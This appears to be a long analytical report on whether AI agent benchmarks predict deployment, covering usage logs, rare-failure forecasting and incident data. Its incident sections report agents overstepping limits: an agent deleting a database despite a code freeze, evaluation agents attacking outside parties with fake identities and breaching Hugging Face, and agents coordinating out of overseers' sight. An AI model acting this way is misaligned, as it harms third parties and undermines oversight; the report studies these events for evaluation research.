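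Selection can also make success rates appear to fall less with task length than they really do. Suppose people give an agent all their ten-minute tasks, and it completes 80% of them. They delegate only the more promising half of their eight-hour tasks, and it completes 50% of those. It would have completed 10% of the rest. The success rate in the log falls from 80% to 50%, but it would have fallen to 30% if people had delegated every task.

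Some evidence suggests that the user's experience matters. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) used a sample of one week's use in February to compare newer users with people who had used Claude for at least six months. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the longer-term users succeeded more often, even after controlling for task type, model, country and use case. They may have become better at choosing tasks within each type and at steering Claude through them. But people who get poor results are also more likely to give up within six months, which would produce the same difference even if no one improved.

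### OpenAI's research tasks and published time horizons

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports success rates for the work OpenAI's research staff give to coding agents. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate for tasks of that length would be less than half as high if only unassisted successes were counted.

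The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the unassisted success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates differed greatly between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some of the table's categories are broader than others and may overlap.

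| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The table shows how large this effect could be. If researchers gave agents one monitoring task for every four tasks of writing code to run models, the overall success rate would be 36%. With three monitoring tasks for every two coding tasks, it would be 57%, without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew noticeably between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating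 longer and higher-level tasks over time, which could hide some of the agents' progress.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and author who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, compared OpenAI's results with published time horizons. He read OpenAI's September chart as showing 86% unassisted success on tasks of less than 15 minutes and an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for the model Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, 12 times as long. Naam also estimated benchmark horizons of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but he derived these from the models' scores on a general index of capability rather than measuring them.

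In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and about nine minutes for similar work at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, and part of the gap probably comes from how each side measures human time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons can vary greatly with the field and with whose completion times serve as the reference. METR uses times for generally skilled programmers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code well, a 15-minute task at OpenAI could be a 150-minute task on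 METR's scale, close to the measured three hours. A tenfold correction would still leave about a threefold gap in the November comparison with OpenAI.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could complete. Suppose an agent's success rate on well-specified tasks that take a person t hours is 12/(12 + t). Its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is three hours. Now suppose that some real requests fail whatever their length, because they are ambiguous, impossible or depend on a broken tool:

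| Share of such requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 10% | 9.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| 15% | 8.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| 20% | 7.2 hours | none |

If 20% of requests are of this kind, even the shortest tasks succeed at most 80% of the time. Naam's figure of 16 minutes already corrects for ambiguous requests and tool errors, and he reports that other assumptions don't change his conclusions much. Even so, a horizon that can shrink from three hours to 45 minutes for reasons unrelated to task length is a poor basis for estimating how many times too high a benchmark is.

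The 50% horizon is more stable. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon in October was probably around two or three hours. That is shorter than METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the previous year, and the gap for current models is presumably larger. Published horizons therefore seem to overstate unassisted success on OpenAI's research tasks, but the evidence isn't enough to calculate a precise factor.

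OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30% of tasks were uncertain and half of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Research tasks with a clear result probably resemble benchmark tasks more than those with an unclear one, so even these records may leave out some of the work that benchmarks represent worst.

### How firms limit the agents they deploy

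Firms select tasks even more strictly than individual users do, because they decide in advance what an agent may attempt. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of 60 deployed systems ran for at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The team also interviewed the developers of 20 deployed systems, 16 of which followed a sequence of tasks their developers had set. One system, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

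Agents are much more reliable on short runs. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and one error ruins the result, a ten-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step job 36% of the time. A benchmark of 50-step jobs would therefore greatly understate the agent's success rate in a product that stops after ten steps so a person can check its work.

Other limits reduce the damage from a failure. One firm's agent investigates faults in live systems but has read-only access, so it can only write a report for an engineer. Other agents work in a sealed-off copy of the system, and automatic checks examine their changes before they reach the real one. Just over half of the surveyed systems served mainly the firm's own employees. The interviewed developers often chose to start there because mistakes do less harm and an expert is nearby.

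Deployment can still be harder than a benchmark in other ways. The interviewed teams had trouble with old software, security rules, and tasks that combine several kinds of data. Some kept an old model running because a newer one broke their agent, whose prompts and tests they had fitted to the old model. A model with a higher benchmark score may therefore do worse in an existing product until developers adapt the product to it.

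These teams rarely used benchmarks to forecast performance. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the product. The other five built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% used human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Fixed rules, the usual method in coding benchmarks, were the least common of the three because most of the work has no quick automatic test. For example, a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may be noticed only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

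The percentages are rough because the numbers behind them are small, many participants came from the team's professional networks, and all the responses date from April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers approach deployment, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The analysis also concentrates on agents that reached at least a pilot, so if a firm tried an agent on contract negotiations and abandoned it, that failure would be missing.

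A good record under restrictions is therefore weak evidence for removing them. The read-only agent couldn't have damaged a live system, so its record doesn't show how often it would if it were allowed to make changes. Unlike usage records, benchmarks can test an agent with those permissions in a simulated system before a firm grants them.

### What usage records miss

Logs reliably show how often people request a kind of task, how long an agent runs and how often someone interrupts it. They are less reliable for judging whether the work was right, partly because an interruption isn't always a sign of failure. When Claude analysed 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

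Unnoticed errors, by contrast, inflate success rates. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's research staff found that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If ten of an agent's 100 reports contain a serious error and users notice the errors in only four, a log based on users' reactions shows a failure rate of 4% instead of 10%. Another agent that made just as many errors would look more successful if users noticed fewer of them.

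Harm outside the session is even harder to see. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. To protect customers' privacy, it also removed groups of actions that too few customers performed. This hardly affects the shares of common tasks, but it excludes the unusual uses that matter most to an argument about rare, serious failures.

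Anthropic (2026) added a survey to the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, partly because its records show little of Claude's effects outside user sessions. A survey can reveal consequences that people know about, but their impressions can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Usage logs, however large, omit the work that people don't delegate to an agent. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and every session began with someone deciding that the agent was worth trying. To find out how an agent would do on the rest of its employees' work, a firm could draw tasks at random from their work lists and give the agent every task drawn, including those that employees would have kept for themselves. Neither a usage log nor an ordinary benchmark can measure this.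 The sample would be representative only if employees listed all their tasks, and many developers in METR's second trial held some back.

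## Evidence on rare and costly failures

Qi and colleagues assert a heavy tail but give no data for it. The term could refer to rare kinds of request, extreme losses, or rare behaviours, where an agent misbehaves in a tiny share of runs even when the requests are ordinary.

These three patterns can occur separately. An office agent could receive thousands of odd requests and handle them all well, and a chatbot that insults one user in ten million does little damage overall. Of the three, only extreme losses would make average harm as hard to estimate as it is under a heavy-tailed distribution. Usage logs are the natural source of evidence on rare requests, but Anthropic's published figures leave out actions that few customers performed. More is known about rare behaviours, because researchers can study them without waiting for a deployment.

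### Forecasting behaviour that a test never showed

When nothing goes wrong in a test, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. An evaluator can learn more by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving on each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) using the elicitation probability, the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability for that request is 0.1%, but a single attempt would almost always make the model look safe.

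To forecast the riskiest prompt in a deployment of n prompts, they:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the share S of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 999 prompts, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
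4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores approach the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

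A straight line means that −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the same factor gives the other rows:

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Forecast for the riskiest prompt |
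|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

An evaluator who tried each of 1,000 such prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but a deployment of a million prompts would probably include one that produces a failure about one time in 18.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make each forecast and up to 90,000 others to check it. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, which suggests that some forecasts were off by a factor of thousands. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with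 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job. The team forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points when no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast matters most. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

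All of these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users bring new tasks to more capable models. Their method therefore helps when a test set is too small, but not when its mix of prompts differs from the mix in deployment.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how much this matters. Suppose that, in the example above, one deployed prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be about 2%. The true figure would be at least 50%, because the deployment would contain around ten such prompts. The forecast is also too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the straight line allows.

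Using real toxic prompts from WildChat, they measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast this probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

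Their remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. They tried this on a simple agent that must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding rare traps, and the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of 14. They believe this is the first use of the method on anything other than language-model behaviour, though the grid is far simpler than an office. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n language-model queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If 0.1% of queries exceed it, the chance for 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

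Applying these methods to a working agent would take many runs, because the probability of a long series of actions is hard to compute directly from the model. Copies of the agent could do these runs in parallel, but even 500 runs of a scenario can't measure probabilities much below 0.2%. The scenarios would still have to represent deployment, and the methods would estimate the probability of misbehaviour but not the size of the loss.

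### Three incidents and the tests that came before them

The database deletion that Qi and colleagues cite happened in July 2025, when a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly ignored a freeze on code changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats it as real data loss. Neither team's account mentions an earlier published test of whether the agent would respect such a freeze. A SWE-bench score couldn't have shown this, because the benchmark's tasks give the system a copy of a project to repair, with no live data to lose.

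The deletion proves that the scenario exists, so a benchmark maker can now build a test around it, but it doesn't show how often agents fail in it. One deletion in 50 runs under a freeze on the platform would suggest a serious defect, while one in 500,000 would suggest a rare one. Neither account gives the number of uneventful runs.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

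| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall share would be about 4% to 15%. They weren't entirely independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left. The share of runs can't be calculated by dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs, which gives 16%, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

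These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents behave this way. AISI had opened the internet to the agents and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration nobody can buy. It had also chosen a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made success within the rules appear impossible to the agent. To forecast from the 8.2% figure, one would need to know how often deployed agents work under such conditions. If one run in 100 did, this behaviour would occur in about 800 runs per million, but if only one in 100,000 did, it would occur in fewer than one per million. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

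AISI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to test whether agents would target outsiders. It cites no earlier test of that question, and it had not anticipated actions this extensive and severe. It discovered them only because its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it is now searching past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Earlier tests may therefore have found no such behaviour partly because the evaluators weren't looking for it.

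Earlier that month, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

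METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was between 20,000 and 100,000, between 0.7% and 3.5% of them joined. But the agents shared discoveries and gave each other assignments, so their actions are closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures. METR also warns that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to analyse the rest.

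OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents combined. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This supports Qi and colleagues' view that evaluators should test pressures in combination. One of these pressures also occurs in deployment, where users sometimes give agents impossible tasks.

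OpenAI created a test for this behaviour only after the incident. The test measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on the same benchmark. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products. A rate measured under the original conditions could therefore overstate what customers would see by a factor of a hundred. OpenAI made this comparison itself, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

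Milder versions of the behaviour had occurred several times. In May, agents in training began to leave each other notes in an internal service and found a way to reach the internet through it. By 4 July, their activity had overloaded the service. An internal team had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who were responsible for the response in July did not understand its significance. Such near misses are easier to count than disasters. Like borderline responses, though, they help with a forecast only if the evaluator knows how often they turn into something worse.

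### What incident databases can measure

Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of events involving agents, from 2022 to September 2026. Real harm occurred in 184 of them, or 38%, but this share depends on how the events became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in actual use and of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. If researchers had published twice as many reports and demonstrations, with the same proportion involving harm, the overall share would have been 24% without any change in how agents behaved. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that their registry can't support estimates of failure rates.

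The registry is more useful for finding gaps in benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. These cases cover three of the registry's 12 points of attack. The registry also contains 92 failures that happened without an attacker. InjecAgent was not designed to test for such failures, but a firm that used it as its only safety test would learn nothing about them.

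*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a larger collection of 695 incidents from two public databases to classify how agents fail the people they deal with. Only 29 of the 979 records found in the initial search duplicated an incident from the other database. The databases have different criteria, but so little overlap suggests that each misses many incidents that the other includes. Neither database includes incidents that nobody noticed or that firms kept quiet.

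### Whether losses have a heavy tail

Estimating a severity tail requires the size of each loss, which the databases rarely include. Kumar and colleagues recorded financial losses in bands but left them out of their analysis because too few records included this information. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. An agent can score high on both without causing any loss.

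The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,498 incidents with AI and other automated systems and has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). But the ratings are ordinal. They rank incidents without showing how much worse one is than another, so they can't establish what share of all harm the worst incidents cause. In a hypothetical set of incidents, 60% are rated 1, 25% are rated 2, 10% are rated 3, 4% are rated 4 and 1% are rated 5. If each rating equals the number of units of harm, the worst 1% of incidents cause 3% of all harm. If each step up the scale means ten times as much harm, they cause 65%.

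Even with a good severity scale, researchers need enough severe cases to study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) graded incidents with self-driving vehicles and found that 96% were negligible or minor, while only three were "substantial". Three cases are too few to show how severe failures are distributed, and vehicles differ from agents that work with software.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising. Its examples include an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and a lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions. Neither of these involves an agent that acts through tools. The largest losses can also rise without a heavy tail, because more incidents mean more chances of a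 large loss. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, the largest of 100 losses averages $5.2 million and the largest of 10,000 averages $9.8 million. The paper says only that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and users make little effort to control extreme risks.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) has no records of agent losses, so it uses evidence from neighbouring fields. It checks that its categories of loss are realistic against 10,037 public cybersecurity incidents, and checks its severity scale against cases such as software outages and ransomware attacks. The costliest of these cases involve billion-dollar disruptions. This makes extreme losses plausible for agents with access to similar systems, but the paper doesn't claim that agent losses follow the same distribution.

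Whether losses from agent failures are heavy-tailed therefore remains unmeasured, and a modest amount of loss data would not settle it. Suppose researchers fit a Pareto distribution, whose tail is heavier when the exponent α is smaller. A standard estimate of α from the k largest losses has a standard error of about α/√k. If the 20 largest losses gave an estimate of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.2. At the low end the average loss would be infinite, while at the high end both the average and the variance would be finite. If the same estimate came from the 400 largest losses, the interval would run from about 1.35 to 1.65.

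Public reports would also bias the estimate, because large losses are more likely to make the news. If the chance of a report rises in proportion to the size of the loss, a true α of 2.5 will appear as 1.5, so a fairly mild tail will look dangerous. Confidential settlements would have the opposite effect if firms hide their largest losses. An insurer's claims records would avoid some of these problems, since they include ordinary losses as well as large ones and the insurer knows how many customers made no claim. But policies usually have a maximum payout, so these records may not show the full size of the largest losses.

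## The case for benchmarks that do not imitate deployment

Estimating an agent's failure rate or average loss requires a sample of tasks that resembles deployment, but many decisions don't depend on those estimates. A firm choosing between two agents may only need to know which is better, and a government following AI progress may only need to know how fast agents are improving. A benchmark whose mix of tasks differs from deployment could still show both correctly. Some tests would even be less useful if they imitated deployment.

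### The right order at the wrong level

Image recognition offers a precedent. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures, made by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, apparently because the new pictures were slightly harder, but the models still ranked in almost exactly the same order.

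Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data also rose together in many other cases, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. On a graph with one kind of accuracy on each axis, the models lie close to a line. Suppose the line is

new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 20.

A model that scores 80% on the old data gets 68% on the new, and a model that scores 90% gets 79%. Both old scores overstate performance on the new data, but the better model stays ahead. Anyone who has tested a few models on both kinds of data can also fit a line to their scores and use it to correct the scores of other models. With this correction, an unrepresentative test can give the right scores as well as the right ranking, provided that new models fall on the same line.

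Models' scores on familiar data don't always correlate strongly with their scores on other data. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially distorted pictures and for a collection of tissue images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and features irrelevant to the task can make the correlation negative, so that the models that score best on familiar data do worst elsewhere.

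The Center for AI Safety's AI judge of freelance work kept the language models in the right order, but a correction to its results that fitted older models didn't fit newer ones.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Language models do many more kinds of work than image classifiers, so their rankings could vary more from one benchmark to another. Even so, benchmarks agree quite well. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

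This agreement suggests that one general factor influences many of the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested for this using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation, and models that scored high on it tended to do well on every major benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks. The number of factors is less certain. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three and another found one, and suggests that the studies differed because they used different tests and models.

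Epoch AI's second, much weaker component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models with a high value did well on agent tasks, such as office work and using a desktop computer, and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. A buyer who relied on the general factor alone would therefore misjudge some models on agent tasks.

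Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the deep world, a model with better scores should also be better at work that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, it will be better at that work only if its developer happened to train it for similar work. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world.

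### What equal preparation changes

Differences in how much models have trained for a test can hide a general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developer trained it more on tasks like those in the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same additional training on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

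The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of pairs on which two benchmarks agreed rose from about 76% to about 88%. The share of variation explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no training examples.

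Zhang and colleagues also argue against simply choosing the benchmark closest to the intended use. Without the extra training, the rankings from the two mathematics benchmarks agreed slightly less with each other (0.55) than with those from the medical benchmarks (0.59). A single pair of mathematics tests is weak evidence, but it shows that benchmarks on the same subject can rank models differently. After equal training, the agreement between the two rose to 0.84.

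A firm that plans to train a model on its own work can take the higher figures as encouragement. A firm that will use the model as released has to rely on the lower ones, because its users will get the model without that extra training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing remains the right way to judge whether a model is ready to deploy. They also tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on mostly multiple-choice questions and no agent tasks.

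### When a common factor keeps the order

Suppose a firm's work is 20% coding and 80% paperwork, while a benchmark is 90% coding and 10% paperwork. Agent A scores ten points higher than agent B on both kinds of work. Agent C is as good as B at coding but better than both A and B at paperwork.

| | Coding | Paperwork | Benchmark score | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 60% | 78% | 64% |
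| Agent B | 70% | 50% | 68% | 54% |
| Agent C | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 66% |

The benchmark overstates the performance of both A and B by 14 points, but A keeps its ten-point lead over B with any mix of tasks because the two agents differ only in general ability. Agent C trails A by 8.5 points on the benchmark but leads it by two points in deployment. C overtakes A once paperwork makes up more than two-thirds of the work.

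A common factor therefore preserves the ranking of agents when they differ more in general ability than in their specialities. This is likely for models released years apart but less likely for the latest models from rival developers, which buyers usually compare. In a post on its benchmark correlations, Epoch AI warns that data spanning a long period raises the correlations, because models from different years differ on almost any task.

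A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let G be the variance of general ability among the models and S the variance of the specific skill that each benchmark adds. If the specific skills are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is G/(G + S). A correlation of 0.73 means that G is 2.7 times S. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability is only a third as large among the latest models, but specific skills vary as much as before. G then falls to a ninth of its old value, and the correlation falls to 0.23. If scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks would agree on the order of a random pair of models 57% of the time, compared with 76% before and 50% by chance.

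People's preferences between models also vary by task. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that rankings for a single language and task showed much clearer preferences than rankings from random subsets of the data. Averaging everything into one overall ranking can hide these preferences.

### Rankings from real use

In *Copilot Arena* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues challenge the idea that coding benchmarks rank models in the same order as real use does. They gave programmers a free editor extension that suggested two code completions from different models, and recorded which one the programmer accepted. They used 11,604 choices by 1,642 people to rank ten models. The ranking's correlations with three coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10, while its correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, was 0.62.

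Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations mainly to the tasks. Their users worked in 103 programming languages and mostly needed code inserted between existing lines, while benchmarks tend to use self-contained problems such as those in coding competitions. Inserting code also requires a particular format, which many models handled badly even when they could write the code. In a preliminary test, a better prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's success from 7.4% to 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56.1% to 73.0%. Chi and colleagues used this prompt in the extension, but models that had trained on insertion may have kept an advantage that the benchmarks didn't measure.

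Ten models are too few to establish that coding benchmarks are useless for ranking. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.57 to 0.69, and the interval for 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.90. Five of the models also had similar results in the middle of the ranking, so small differences could reorder them. The users typically chose within seven seconds, before they could know whether the code would cause trouble later. The models also completed code as people typed, a much smaller task than an agent's.

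More recent comparisons include agents. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual skills agents need, compares its rankings with those of SpatialWorld, in which models interact with an environment. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects evidence on whether agents' public rankings persist on hidden tests, including results from planning and execution tracks. *AgentPulse* (2026) compares a ranking based only on benchmarks with one that also uses signs of adoption and activity around each agent.

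| Rankings compared | Models or agents | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVQA's spatial planning and SpatialWorld's physical tasks | 12 | 0.90 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Planning track | 20 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.87 |
| AgentPulse, with and without signs of use | 11 | 0.25 | −0.41 to 0.74 |
| Execution track | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

AgentVQA provides the best support for tests that don't imitate deployment, because it ranked models in almost the same order as SpatialWorld without using interaction, as SpatialWorld does. But both benchmarks tested the same kind of skill, and AgentVQA's correlations with three general benchmarks were only 0.44 to 0.67. Testing the right skill may therefore matter more for ranking models correctly than copying the setting. However, SpatialWorld is itself a benchmark, so its ranking may also differ from the one in deployment.

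AgentPulse's low correlation is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks. Its rankings by benchmark score and by popularity disagree on 22 of 55 pairs of agents, but an agent can be popular because it is cheap, well advertised or already part of a product people use. A firm therefore can't use download counts to tell which agent makes fewer mistakes.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in users' ratings of a software agent with changes in benchmark scores when the model behind the agent changed. Across types of task, the correlation between these changes was 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, but −0.11 for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. We would expect this if models from the same developer have the same specialities and differ mainly in general ability. With only seven benchmarks and two pairs of models, the difference could also be due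 to chance.

Coding agents now have a ranking like Copilot Arena's, called Agent Arena, which ranks models by what happened in real users' sessions, including whether the agent completed the task. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares it with other rankings of five current models. Five models form only ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's τ by 0.2. The models also ran with different reasoning-effort settings in different rankings, which could reverse a pair by itself. A convincing test would need many agents, each with the same settings in the benchmark and in real use.

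### Newer models and faster workers

If benchmark progress reflects real value, people should get more done with newer models. Merali (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later a model was released.

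Newer models also do better on benchmarks, but the size of the gain would have been hard to predict from them. By METR's estimate, time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, more than tripling each year. The 8% may also overstate the gain from newer models. Merali assigned the control group zero months of progress, so part of the estimate could reflect the difference between having AI and having none.

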